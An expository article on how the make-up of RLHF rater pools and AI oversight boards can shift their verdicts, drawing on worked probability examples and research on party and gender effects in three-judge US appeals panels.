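# How the Make-up of Human Feedback Panels and AI Oversight Boards Affects Their Judgments

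## What a panel's composition can change, and how

Companies that develop AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems do. Most of these people are raters, who read a model's answers, usually alone, and record which answer is better or whether an answer is harmful. A much smaller number sit on oversight boards, standing bodies that review a company's decisions and argue about them before ruling. Raters vary in politics, background and expertise, as do board members. Anyone recruiting a rater pool (all the raters whose judgments feed one dataset) or choosing board members therefore has reason to ask whether a different mix of people would reach different verdicts.

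A panel's composition can change its verdict because different people are voting or because members change one another's votes. These two effects look alike from outside the panel. Recruiting more widely deals with the first but may do little about the second, which depends on who hears from whom, and when.

### How ratings train a model

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will reproduce harmful writing as readily as good writing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for steering it toward answers that people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one rater judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the resulting preference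 data to train a reward model, which scores new outputs by predicting how the raters would have judged them. Fourth, the developer fine-tunes the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that developers repeat this cycle with updated preference data, so later raters judge a model that earlier raters have shaped.

Each rating carries very little information. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five- and eight-point scales for comparing two responses, which developers commonly reduce to a record of which response won, even though both may be wrong. Lambert also places RLHF within a larger set of training methods, some of which use tasks with checkable answers, and says RLHF is mainly for style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people differ on these matters and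 no answer key exists, so the choice of raters can affect the results more than it would in arithmetic. Little is known about who the raters are. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the newest ones is not public.

### What an oversight board does

A board handles few cases and spends far longer on each. Meta's Oversight Board (2026), for example, consists of 20 experts whose decisions on individual posts bind the company. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, distinguish such binding decisions from advisory recommendations, which a company may decline as long as it responds publicly. They want AI developers to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Both sit on Meta's board, so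 they are hardly neutral about this kind of board, but their distinction is useful because a change in membership matters more where the company must follow the board's decisions.

Among AI developers, OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee with some of these powers. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until they address its concerns. O'Brien (2025) counted four members in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel...*, and the OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who did early research on RLHF. One new member could plausibly change the rulings of such a small committee. Outsiders can't check whether this happens because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Its chair, Zico Kolter, would not tell O'Brien whether it had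 ever halted a release.

### Counting different votes, and changing them

A panel here is the small group that judges one item or case, whether drawn from a rater pool, a board or a court. A composition effect is any change in a panel's verdict caused by who sits on it, and it has two parts. The headcount effect is the change that occurs because different members cast different votes, without affecting how anyone else votes. The panel effect occurs when a member votes differently because of who the other members are.

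The distinction comes from research on the US federal courts of appeals, where three judges hear each case. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) distinguishes the "sheer number of people leaning in a certain direction" from the judges' influence on one another, and illustrates the first with a small calculation. The same calculation applies to AI raters, with the same numbers.

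Suppose three people decide by majority vote whether a response is unsafe. Each votes independently, and a type A member votes "unsafe" with probability 0.7, a type B member with probability 0.4. A panel of two A members and one B member (AAB) can reach an "unsafe" verdict in two ways. Both A members may vote "unsafe", with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, whatever B votes. Or the A members may split, with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and B then votes "unsafe" with probability 0.4. The total probability is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.658. The same method gives the probabilities for the other panels.

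| Panel | Calculation | Probability of an "unsafe" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 | 0.784 |
| AAB | 0.7² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.658 |
| ABB | 0.4² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.496 |
| BBB | 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 | 0.352 |

The chance of an "unsafe" verdict falls by more than half from one end of the table to the other, even though no member has influenced another. Majority voting also widens the disagreement. Two individuals of different types are 30 percentage points apart, while the two one-sided panels (panels drawn wholly from one type) are 43 points apart. The effect depends on the types disagreeing about the item. If A and B members were equally likely to call a response unsafe, all four rows would be identical.

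Preference data can show a headcount effect even when no panel votes. Suppose each comparison goes to a single rater, and type A raters prefer the more cautious of two responses with probability 0.7, while type B raters do so with probability 0.4. In a pool that is two-thirds A, 60% of the recorded choices favor caution. A common kind of reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the difference between two responses' scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. Here the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about +0.41, so fine-tuning pushes the language model toward the cautious response. With only B raters, 40% of the choices favor caution, the difference is about −0.41, and fine-tuning pushes the model toward the less cautious response.

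Members can also influence each other. If being with the two A members raises the lone B member's chance of voting "unsafe" from 0.4 to 0.55, the panel's chance of an "unsafe" verdict rises from 0.658 to 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.55 = 0.721. That is an increase of only about 6 points, compared with 15 for B, because B's vote still decides the verdict only when the A members split.

A lone member can also influence the other two, as McCloud (2025) stresses in a review of research on the courts in *In Pursuit of Quality*. If B's presence lowers each A member from 0.7 to 0.6 and B stays at 0.4, the panel's verdict rate drops to 0.552. That is a change of about 11 points, compared with 6 from B's own shift, because two votes have shifted instead of one, though each by less than B's did. If B and the A members all shift, the rate is 0.624. Each member's own rate is then at least 10 points from what it would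 have been alone, but the verdict rate is within four points of the no-influence figure, so someone who saw only the verdicts could easily conclude that the members had not influenced one another.

So verdicts alone are a poor guide to panel effects. A better method is to predict the verdicts from how members vote on their own, and to treat any gap between the predicted and actual verdicts as a sign of influence. Sunstein and colleagues did roughly this, and found that one-sided panels of judges were 35 points apart where headcount predicted 23. They also pointed out that the method is weaker for courts because appeals judges never vote alone, so nobody has a clean measure of what each would have done without colleagues. People who run AI panels are better placed because they can ask every member for a private first vote, recorded before that member sees or hears the others' judgments.

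The definition of a panel effect doesn't specify its cause. A member might respond to a colleague's vote, to the colleague's arguments, or to the knowledge that someone from the other camp is present. For judges, Kim (2009), in *Deliberation and strategy on the United States courts of appeals*, called the effect well documented and its causes less well understood. The cause matters a good deal in designing a panel, because some of these causes can't operate if members never meet. A rater who sees only an anonymous tally of other people's votes can respond to the votes but has no arguments to weigh.

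### When like-minded people talk

A third pattern is group polarization, in which like-minded people tend to hold a more extreme version of their original view after discussing it. For example, a group that began mildly in favor of a restriction ends up strongly in favor.

Polarization overlaps with the panel effect, since people who polarize are changing their votes in response to the other members. It deserves its own name because it calls for a different comparison and a different precaution. Researchers look for a panel effect by comparing the same kind of member on panels of different make-up, but they can find polarization in a single one-sided panel by comparing the same people before and after they talk. An organizer who cannot change the membership can still guard against polarization by changing whether and when the members confer.

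The same example shows how much polarization could add. If discussion raises each AAA member's chance of voting "unsafe" from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowers each BBB member's from 0.4 to 0.3, the panels' chances of an "unsafe" verdict become 0.896 and 0.216. The gap between the panels grows from 43 points to 68. Moderate changes in individuals, all in the same direction, add up to a large change in what the panel decides. The 10-point shifts are invented for illustration, and the true sizes have to come from experiments on real groups.

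### Why raters and boards pose different questions

Raters who work alone can show only the headcount effect. They do not know who else has judged the item, so they cannot moderate one another, as judges do, or encourage one another to go further. Putting a conservative and a progressive rater in the same pool changes the average of their ratings, which may be well worth doing, but it does not make either rater more moderate. Boards that deliberate can show all three patterns at once.

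Raters who work alone and never meet may still influence one another's answers. Coyne lists two common checks on raters' work: agreement with other raters, and agreement with "gold" labels that the designers wrote. Designers also have to decide whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. A rater who knows about such checks has a reason to record the answer they expect others to give. Removal also changes the make-up of the pool directly. If type B raters disagree with the majority more often, a rule that drops frequent dissenters will remove them at a higher rate, and the pool that produces the data will be less mixed than the pool the developer recruited.

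Anyone setting up a rater pool has to decide whose votes to collect and how to combine them. Setting up a board also involves a harder question, which is how its particular members will influence one another's votes and whether that influence will make the judgment better or only more uniform.

Whether one panel is better than another depends on its members' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the wider population, to decide how a system behaves. If raters are extending the developer's judgment, a verdict that depends on which raters took part is an error, and clearer instructions may fix it. If they represent a population, verdicts should depend on the panel's mix,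 and the fault would be a mix that doesn't match the population. If they provide evidence about a technical fact, an expert's vote may deserve more weight than a layperson's, whatever the population looks like. A developer who has not decided which role raters have cannot tell whether a composition effect is a defect.

The practical decisions then come in a rough order. The first is whether the effect of composition is large enough to justify the cost of balancing a panel. Appeals courts offer a good measurement of how much colleagues influence one another, because they assign judges to panels at random, but the organizer has to check whether the reasons judges shift apply to raters and reviewers at all. Next, the organizer decides which differences to balance in recruitment and how to mix experts, ordinary raters and AI judges. The aggregation rule, which turns several votes into one verdict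 or training signal, comes after recruitment because no rule can recover the views of people who were never asked. The organizer then decides whether members may talk before they judge. A standing board also needs rules for how members get and keep their seats. The last step is to test the chosen design by giving the same items to panels of different make-up and comparing the verdicts with the members' private first votes.

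## How far colleagues move a judge's vote: evidence from three-judge appeals panels

Whether balancing a panel is worth the trouble depends on how much a person's vote changes with who else is on the panel. The best measurements come from the US federal courts of appeals, also called circuit courts, which review the decisions of trial courts. Any two of the three judges on a panel can decide the case.

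These courts work much like an experiment. Each circuit forms its panels by a procedure that resembles a lottery, so the same judge may sit with two Republican appointees one month and two Democratic appointees the next. The cases that reach one-sided panels should therefore be as strong, on average, as those that reach mixed ones. Every judge's vote and appointing president are on record, and researchers use that president's party as a stand-in for the judge's ideology.

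The appointing president's party is a rough stand-in for a judge's ideology. It groups all Republican appointees together, whether Gerald Ford or Ronald Reagan chose them. Harry Edwards, a former chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, has objected that it is too crude to support conclusions about ideology. In *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, Cohen (2024) concedes that the measure is crude but replies that a noisy label makes measured differences smaller than the real ones. That is correct, but party may also be correlated with other things, such as a judge's earlier career, so an effect of party isn't necessarily an effect of ideology.

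Panel assignment is not perfectly random either. In *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Chilton and Levy (2015) collected more than 10,000 panels that sat between September 2008 and August 2013. They simulated over a billion random panels from the same judges and compared the distribution of Republican appointees on the real and simulated panels. In several circuits, the ideological balance of the real panels differed from what random assignment would produce, and Chilton and Levy were roughly 97% confident that chance could not explain the overall pattern. They suspected nothing improper. Court staff space out judges' sittings, work around vacations and accommodate the preferences of senior judges, who have lighter caseloads. If senior judges lean one way ideologically, those accommodations will shift the balance of some panels.

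Cohen describes such departures from random assignment as small and unrelated to anything researchers study, which is hard to reconcile with a finding about ideological balance. A better defense of comparing panels is that courts form panels and assign cases in separate steps, as Chilton and Levy note. A circuit that seats too few one-sided panels can still give each panel an ordinary mix of cases, which keeps the comparison fair. The comparison would be unfair if certain kinds of case went to certain kinds of panel. The courts provide a slightly flawed experiment, but it is still far better than comparing people who chose their own colleagues.

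### Votes by party and by company

Sunstein and colleagues tested three predictions. The first, "ideological voting," is that Democratic appointees cast more liberal votes than Republican appointees. The second, "ideological dampening," is that a judge's usual tendency weakens beside two colleagues from the other party. The third, "ideological amplification," is that this tendency strengthens beside two colleagues from the same party.

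They gathered 4,958 published decisions, containing 14,874 votes, in thirteen areas of law where they expected ideology to matter, including abortion, affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. They coded each vote by its result. For example, a vote to give a sex discrimination plaintiff any relief counted as liberal, as did a vote to reject an industry's challenge to an environmental rule. In three areas, appointees of the two parties barely differed. The shares of liberal votes in the other ten were as follows.

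| Judge voting | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democratic appointee | 45% | 51% | 63% |

All three predictions hold in this table. The most surprising result is that a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees votes almost exactly like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees (44% and 45%).

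In the same data, Republican and Democratic appointees vote more alike when they sit together. On panels with two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee, the Republican appointees cast liberal votes 35% of the time and the Democratic appointee 45%, a gap of 10 points in the same cases. On panels with two Democratic appointees and one Republican appointee, the gap is 7 points. The gap is 33 points between Republican appointees on all-Republican panels and Democratic appointees on all-Democratic panels, who hear comparable but separate cases.

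Averaged over all thirteen areas, a judge's own party makes a difference of 13 points and the colleagues' party 14. Sunstein and his coauthors conclude that colleagues matter at least as much as the judge's own affiliation, but the 14 points come from replacing two people and the 13 from replacing one. Their regression also estimates the effect of replacing a single colleague. It holds the circuit and the area of law constant, which matters because a circuit full of Democratic appointees may also have more liberal precedents. Starting from a Republican appointee with two Republican colleagues, swapping one colleague for a Democratic appointee multiplies the odds of a liberal vote by about 1.33. Swapping both multiplies them by about 1.77, and making the judge a Democratic appointee instead multiplies them by about 1.78. Each colleague therefore counts for about half as much as the judge's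 own party. Democratic appointees seemed somewhat more responsive to their colleagues than Republican appointees, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### From votes to verdicts

Across all thirteen areas, panels of three Republican appointees (RRR) reached a liberal result 34% of the time, RRD panels 39%, RDD panels 50%, and panels of three Democratic appointees (DDD) 61%. A litigant's chance of winning can therefore differ by 27 percentage points depending on which judges are assigned, although DDD panels still reached a conservative result in about four cases out of ten.

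Some of that spread comes simply from how many appointees of each party sit on a panel. The earlier comparison between an actual gap of 35 points and a predicted 23 covers the areas where panel results differed by composition. Sunstein and colleagues based the prediction on the average rates of liberal voting in those areas, 34% for Republican appointees and 50% for Democratic appointees. Running their calculation for each kind of panel shows where the extra 12 points come from.

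| Panel | Liberal results predicted from headcount | Liberal results observed |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | 27% | 29% |
| RRD | 34% | 36% |
| RDD | 42% | 49% |
| DDD | 50% | 64% |

Results for panels with a Republican majority are within two points of the prediction. Nearly all of the excess comes from panels with a Democratic majority, especially all-Democratic panels.

The figure of 12 points is uncertain because the prediction uses the 34% and 50% figures, which come from judges who were already sitting with colleagues. If mixed panels bring judges' votes closer together, the two parties would differ more when voting alone, and the headcount prediction should be larger.

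The calculation also treats the three votes as independent, which they are not. Independent judges with these rates would split on at least two-thirds of one-sided panels. *The Influence of Women and Racial Minorities under Panel Decision-Making* (Farhang and Wawro, 2002) reviews research showing that appeals judges dissent in only about 6% to 8% of cases. One reason is surely that all three judges read the same briefs, and a strong claim tends to win all three votes. In the extreme case, every judge ranks the claims identically from strongest to weakest, and the parties differ only in how strong a claim must be to win their judges' votes. Republican appointees would accept the strongest 34% and Democratic appointees the strongest 50%. The majority party's threshold would then decide every case, and one-sided panels would be only 16 points apart if judges did not influence each other, so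 the headcount prediction would be too large.

These errors have opposite effects, and nobody can tell from the courts' records which is larger. The evidence for the direction of the panel effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. Two judges from the same party already have enough votes to decide a case, yet panels with a third judge from that party reach markedly different results, at least among Democratic appointees.

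### Large effects in some areas, none in others

These averages combine areas of law with very different results. In affirmative action cases, Republican appointees voted to uphold the program 37% of the time on all-Republican panels and 65% of the time when outnumbered by Democratic appointees. That was more often than outnumbered Democratic appointees, who voted to uphold it 61% of the time. In sex discrimination cases, sitting only with colleagues from the same party amplified party differences mostly among Democratic appointees. They voted for the plaintiff 75% of the time on all-Democratic panels, and no more than 50% of the time when the panel included at least one Republican appointee.

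Environmental cases have the longest history in this research. In 1997, Richard Revesz published a study of challenges to the Environmental Protection Agency in the D.C. Circuit, which hears most such cases. According to Sunstein and colleagues, he found that panels with a Republican majority reversed the agency in over half of industry's challenges, and panels with a Democratic majority in fewer than 15%. He also concluded that the ideology of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own ideology did. Sunstein and colleagues extended his data to cover 1970 to 2002. Republican appointees sided with the agency against industry 27% of the time when both colleagues were Republican appointees, 50% when one was a Democratic appointee and 63% when both were. Democratic appointees moved much less, from 63% with two Republican appointees to 72% with two other Democratic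 appointees. Revesz found that Democratic appointees' votes shifted when environmental groups brought the challenge, but he had too few of those cases to rule out chance.

In abortion and capital punishment cases, judges' votes differed by party but apparently did not depend on their colleagues. Democratic appointees cast pro-choice votes 70% of the time and Republican appointees 49%. For Republican appointees, the rate was 50% on all-Republican panels and 53% when they were outnumbered. For Democratic appointees, it was 73% on all-Democratic panels and 68% when they were outnumbered. In capital cases, Democratic appointees voted for the defendant slightly more often beside two Republican appointees (40%) than beside two Democratic ones (37%). Sunstein and colleagues suggest that judges hold convictions on these subjects too firmly for colleagues to shift them. But they had only 101 abortion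 cases and 181 capital cases, and samples that small could easily miss the usual 14-point colleague effect. The results therefore don't establish that people with strong moral views are immune to influence.

Small samples also weaken some of the evidence for the predictions. Sunstein and colleagues list campaign finance and race discrimination among the areas that fit, but neither a judge's party nor fellow panel members had a statistically significant effect in either area. They had only 55 campaign finance cases.

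In criminal appeals, property-rights claims and challenges to the reach of federal power, neither the appointing president's party nor a judge's colleagues made a meaningful difference to how the judge voted. Republican appointees voted for criminal defendants 33% of the time and Democratic appointees 36%, even though the researchers had picked three circuits with a reputation for bitter splits over criminal law. They suggest that precedent may leave judges little room to differ, or that the two parties' appointees may simply agree, but they cannot tell which.

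Under either explanation, spending money to balance a panel of raters politically gains nothing on items where conservatives and progressives already agree, as they may about which of two summaries is more accurate. But those items are hard to identify in advance, since even experienced observers of the courts guessed wrong about criminal appeals. A much larger study later complicated these findings further.

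### Routine cases

Sunstein and colleagues chose controversial subjects and read only published opinions. Judges publish the opinions they expect to matter as precedents and leave the rest, mostly simpler cases, unpublished. Edwards called ignoring unpublished decisions "a glaring mistake", because it excludes the cases where partisanship seems least likely.

Cohen addresses this objection with about 670,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, most of them unpublished, on every kind of subject the courts handle. Cohen predicted that Democratic appointees would side more often with whichever party looked weaker: the criminal defendant, the prisoner, the immigrant, or the individual facing a company. Cohen tested this prediction on the roughly 553,000 cases that had such a party. If the weaker party appealed, a full or partial reversal or an order to reconsider counted as a win for it. If the stronger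 party appealed, the weaker party won when the court left the lower court's decision in place. The table gives the share of cases the weaker party won.

| Type of case | RRR | RRD | RDD | DDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal appeals | 11% | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Prisoners against officials | 14% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Immigrants against the government | 10% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| Individuals against institutions | 25% | 27% | 29% | 33% |
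| Private parties against the US government | 18% | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Petitions that start in the appeals court | 7% | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| All six types | 15% | 16% | 17% | 20% |

Comparing panels within the same circuit and year, and adjusting for the judges' gender, race and experience, widens the overall difference slightly, to 13% on all-Republican panels against 20% on all-Democratic ones. The pattern appears in every circuit and under every president in the period. Even in the roughly 80,000 civil cases where neither side looked weaker, panels with more Democratic appointees overturned the lower court more often.

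In criminal appeals, Sunstein and colleagues found no effect across 1,176 cases, while Cohen found a 5-point difference between one-sided panels across about 199,000. The two results are compatible because a gap that small would be very hard to detect in the smaller sample, so the earlier study is better read as finding no large effect.

Cohen presents the influence of party as pervasive, and the proportional effects support this. Moving from an all-Republican to an all-Democratic panel raises the weaker side's success rate by 45% in published cases and 47% in unpublished ones. But the weaker side starts from 29% in published cases and only 10% in unpublished ones, so it gains about 13 extra wins per hundred published cases and about 5 per hundred unpublished ones. In that sense, Edwards was right that studies of published cases exaggerate how many outcomes depend on which judges are assigned.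 Among civil cases, subject matter made less difference than one might expect, with a rise of about 11 points on ideologically charged subjects and 9 on the others. For a reviewer's routine caseload, a sensible starting guess is therefore a difference of several points between opposing one-sided panels, well short of the 27 points found in the controversial cases.

Edwards and Patricia Wald, another former chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, also argued that judges of both parties must agree about what the law requires, because nearly all decisions are unanimous. About 97% of the decisions in Cohen's data are unanimous, but when Cohen looked at those alone, their results still varied with the panel's make-up. Three judges can agree on a different answer from the one three other judges would have agreed on. A lack of dissent on an oversight board is therefore poor evidence that its membership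 doesn't matter.

Cohen's study tracks what panels decided rather than how each judge voted, so it cannot cleanly separate judges' influence on each other from the number of votes on each side, but the results for lone judges offer a clue. Replacing one member of an all-Democratic panel with a Republican appointee lowers the weaker side's success rate from 20% to 17%, whereas replacing one member of an all-Republican panel with a Democratic appointee raises it only from 15% to 16%. If judges voted independently and the majority decided, the two changes would be nearly equal. Cohen's tests confirm that the imbalance is not due to chance in most types of case, but they leave the reason open. The imbalance matches the earlier finding that most of the unexplained movement occurs on panels with a Democratic majority, although environmental cases, where Republican appointees accounted for most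 of the movement, are an exception.

### Gender and discrimination cases

A colleague's gender may matter as well as their party. In employment discrimination cases, Farhang and Wawro found that having women on a panel raised the chance of a decision for the plaintiff, even when men outnumbered them. They found no such effect for judges from racial minorities.

Influence over colleagues matters a great deal to a small group of judges because its members rarely sit together. In a circuit of 15 judges, two of whom belong to the group, Farhang and Wawro calculate that both will land on the same panel only about 3% of the time, so the group could almost never outvote its colleagues. But at least one of the two will sit on about 37% of panels. If one member is enough to change how the others vote, the group can affect many times more cases than it could by votes alone.

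Later research on gender mostly agrees. Kastellec (2011), in *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time*, cites studies by Jennifer Peresie and by Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin, who also found that male judges were more likely to support discrimination claims when a woman sat with them. The exception is Sunstein and colleagues, who found in 470 sexual harassment cases that female judges were no more likely than male judges to vote for the plaintiff, and that sitting with a woman made no difference either. Evidence on race is similarly split. Kastellec also cites Charles Cameron and Craig Cummings, who found that a nonwhite judge's presence made a liberal ruling more likely in affirmative action cases.

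Some of this inconsistency probably reflects differences in the kinds of cases studied. Earlier studies that Farhang and Wawro review found that women on the appeals courts voted differently from men in employment discrimination cases but not in criminal procedure or obscenity cases. The same review cites a survey in which 81% of female federal judges, and none of the men, named sex discrimination as a major problem in the legal profession. A woman hearing a discrimination case may well know something her colleagues have never had reason to notice, but there is much less reason to expect this in a case about search warrants. The evidence therefore supports including people whose experience bears on the items under review, but gives little support to the idea that any visible difference among members will moderate a panel.

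### How recent the pattern is, and how often it matters

Most of this evidence covers a fairly short period of American history. Kastellec analyzed about 11,500 published decisions from 1961 to 2002, drawn from a random sample that included both controversial and routine cases. Until the mid-1980s, all-Republican and all-Democratic panels did not consistently differ. Between 1981 and 1985, both reached liberal results about 45% of the time. The gap then widened, and by 2000 to 2002 all-Democratic panels reached liberal results 52% of the time, compared with 29% for all-Republican panels.

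Influence between colleagues appeared at about the same time, mainly among Democratic appointees. In the last years of the sample, adding one Republican appointee to a Democratic majority lowered the rate of liberal results by 17 points, while adding one Democratic appointee to a Republican majority had almost no effect. Kastellec's most likely explanation for the split is that presidents, especially Republicans from Reagan onward, began to choose judges more for their ideology. If so, the size of a panel effect depends on which groups are studied and when. The labels "Republican" and "Democrat" predicted little about judges' votes in 1975 and a good deal in 2000, so someone recruiting raters can't assume that a label that predicts judgments this year will continue to do so.

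Kastellec also examined how often panels are one-sided, with all three judges appointed by the same party, a question most of the literature had not addressed. Since 1954, about 70% to 80% of panels have usually included appointees of both parties, which is roughly what chance would give. If each party appointed half the judges in a pool, a random draw of three is one-sided with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so three panels in four are mixed. Mixed panels are much less common when the pool is lopsided. By the end of Harry Truman's presidency in 1953, Democratic appointees held 84% of the seats, and a random draw of three from such a pool is mixed only about 40% of the time.

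Some legal scholars want a rule that every panel include appointees of both parties. Kastellec doubts that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks, and the figures from Sunstein and colleagues allow a rough check. If a pool of judges split evenly between the parties heard 100 controversial cases, about 12 or 13 would go to all-Democratic panels and as many to all-Republican ones. Replacing one judge on each of these panels with an appointee of the other party would lower the rate of liberal results from 61% to 50% on the Democratic panels and raise it from 34% to 39% on the Republican ones. About two of the 100 cases would come out differently, and the overall share of liberal results would barely change because the two shifts run in opposite directions. The benefit would therefore be small overall, though it could matter a lot to a litigant who would otherwise face a one-sided panel.

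The same arithmetic applies to a large, balanced rater pool that sends each item to three randomly chosen people, because most panels will already be mixed. It does not apply to a standing board whose members hear every case together. Courts redraw their panels constantly, so a one-sided panel is soon replaced, but a four-person board that leans one way will lean that way in every ruling until a member leaves. For such a board, the 27-point gap between one-sided panels of judges better indicates what is at stake in contested cases than the figure of two in a hundred.

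## Checking whether the reasons judges shift apply to raters and reviewers

The court figures apply to raters and reviewers only if the reasons judges shift also apply to them. A higher court can reverse appeals judges, who usually issue one opinion for the whole panel and work with the same colleagues for years. None of these conditions apply to a contractor who rates chatbot answers at home, though some apply to an oversight board.

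Any explanation of why judges shift has to account for those in the majority, who shift even though they could outvote the third member. In 787 sex discrimination decisions from 1995 to 2002, Kim found that Republican appointees voted for the plaintiff 26% of the time on all-Republican panels and 38% when one colleague was a Democratic appointee. Democratic appointees voted for the plaintiff 79% of the time on all-Democratic panels and 52% when one colleague was a Republican appointee.

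### A colleague who can alert a higher court

Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, proposed that one reason judges listen to an outnumbered colleague is that the colleague is a potential whistleblower. Suppose two judges want a result that binding doctrine does not allow. The third can write a dissent explaining how they departed from the doctrine, and the Supreme Court or the full circuit may then reverse them. The two expect this, so they stay within the doctrine. The theory applies only where there is a reviewing body and a rule clear enough for that body to recognize a breach. It also predicts that the outnumbered judge will have influence mainly when the doctrine favors that judge's side.

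Cross and Tiller tested the theory on D.C. Circuit decisions from 1991 to 1995 that applied *Chevron*. This Supreme Court precedent, since overruled, required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. When following *Chevron* meant accepting a policy the majority probably disliked, one-sided panels followed it in 7 of 21 cases (33%) and mixed panels in 47 of 76 (62%). When the majority probably liked the policy, one-sided panels followed *Chevron* in 10 of 14 cases (71%) and mixed panels in 37 of 44 (84%). This second gap, of 13 points, could easily be chance. If it is real, mixed panels defer to agencies more in general, and whistleblowing could account for only about 16 of the 29 points in the first comparison.

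The theory is weak where it relies on fear of reversal. By Kim's figures, judges dissent in about 10% of appeals, while the Supreme Court reviews roughly 0.14% of appeals decisions and full circuits rehear fewer than 1%. Cross and Tiller also had doubts, because Republican panel majorities often accepted liberal agency policies even though the Supreme Court leaned conservative in those years and gave them little reason to fear reversal. They therefore put more weight on a second version of the theory, in which the outnumbered judge makes the majority notice that it is bending the rule, perhaps unconsciously. This version requires a standard that all three judges accept but no higher court, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. Harry Edwards, the former chief judge who criticized the use of party labels, called the whistleblower hypothesis "absurd", and his colleague Patricia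 Wald wrote that threats to dissent rarely change what a panel does.

Kim designed a test to separate strategy from deliberation. If judges vote based on how a reviewing court might respond, their influence on one another should depend on which side that court is likely to take. If they respond only to what happens within the panel, the reviewing court's leanings should make no difference. She measured how often judges voted against their expected ideology, for example when a Republican appointee sided with a plaintiff, and compared panels whose outnumbered judge was ideologically closer to the reviewing court with panels whose majority was closer.

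The circuit's leanings made a difference, but the Supreme Court's did not. When the outnumbered judge was closer to the full circuit, the majority judges voted along ideological lines less often and the outnumbered judge did so more often. So panel effects depend partly on the wider circuit. Kim considered the result consistent with strategy, but she was right to leave the mechanism open. A circuit with many Democratic appointees probably has more liberal precedents, which would give a lone Democratic appointee better arguments even if nobody worried about review. Linkous and Tiller, in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, objected that she had wrongly rejected the whistleblower theory by leaving out the role of doctrine. Kim replied in *Exploring Panel Effects* that she had never set out to test the theory.

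### Information that a one-sided panel does not look for

Spitzer and Talley (2011), in *Left, Right, and Center*, offer an explanation based on research effort. In their model, judges want the ruling to fit the facts but start with different leanings. The variable *x* represents the facts, with positive values favoring a conservative ruling, and θ represents a judge's leaning. A judge prefers the conservative ruling when the expected value of *x*, plus θ, is above zero. All three judges see the same record. Any of them can also put in effort to investigate further, for instance by studying the documents more closely or searching for precedents, and the others learn whatever that judge finds. The majority then decides.

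Suppose Republican appointees have a leaning of +1 and Democratic appointees −1, and the expected value of *x* given the record is −0.75. The facts favor the liberal side, but Republican appointees still narrowly prefer the conservative ruling, because −0.75 + 1 = +0.25. Further investigation would change their minds only if it pushed the estimate of *x* below −1. With the precision Spitzer and Talley assume in their numerical example, the chance of this is about 31%.

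A judge who is about to lose gains far more from investigating. In the model, a judge's loss is the squared distance between *x* + θ and the ruling, which is +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal. Switching from a conservative to a liberal ruling improves the judge's payoff by −4(*x* + θ). Averaged over everything the investigation might find, counting zero when the ruling stays the same, the gain is about 0.42 for a Republican appointee and 2.93 for a Democratic one. If investigating lowers a judge's payoff by 1, nobody on an all-Republican panel will do it, and the ruling is certain to be conservative. A lone Democratic appointee will investigate, which gives the ruling a 31% chance of being liberal even though no judge's leaning has changed.

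The two Republican appointees also gain 0.42 each without doing any work, so the mixed panel makes a better decision even by their standards. This differs from a member simply giving in. But a judge whose side is already ahead may prefer that nobody investigate, since new facts could only cost that side the ruling.

The influence of female judges on male colleagues fits this explanation. Spitzer and Talley report that Boyd, Epstein and Martin looked for this influence in thirteen areas of law and found a significant effect only in employment sex discrimination, where a woman is most likely to have information to add. Spitzer and Talley also calibrated their model to existing data on panels, but votes alone do not show which judge did the research, and several other explanations predict the same moderation. The model applies only if members have time to investigate and a way to share what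 they find, such as discussion or perhaps an exchange of written notes.

### The cost of disagreeing, and bargaining over the text

*Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) argues that judges often go along with a decision they oppose because a dissent takes effort, annoys colleagues and rarely has much influence. A dissent makes the majority opinion about 20% longer, since the majority's author has to answer the criticism, and later courts seldom cite dissents. Judges on a small circuit sit together often, so they have more to lose from bad feeling. As the theory predicts, dissents are rarer on circuits with fewer judges or heavier caseloads.

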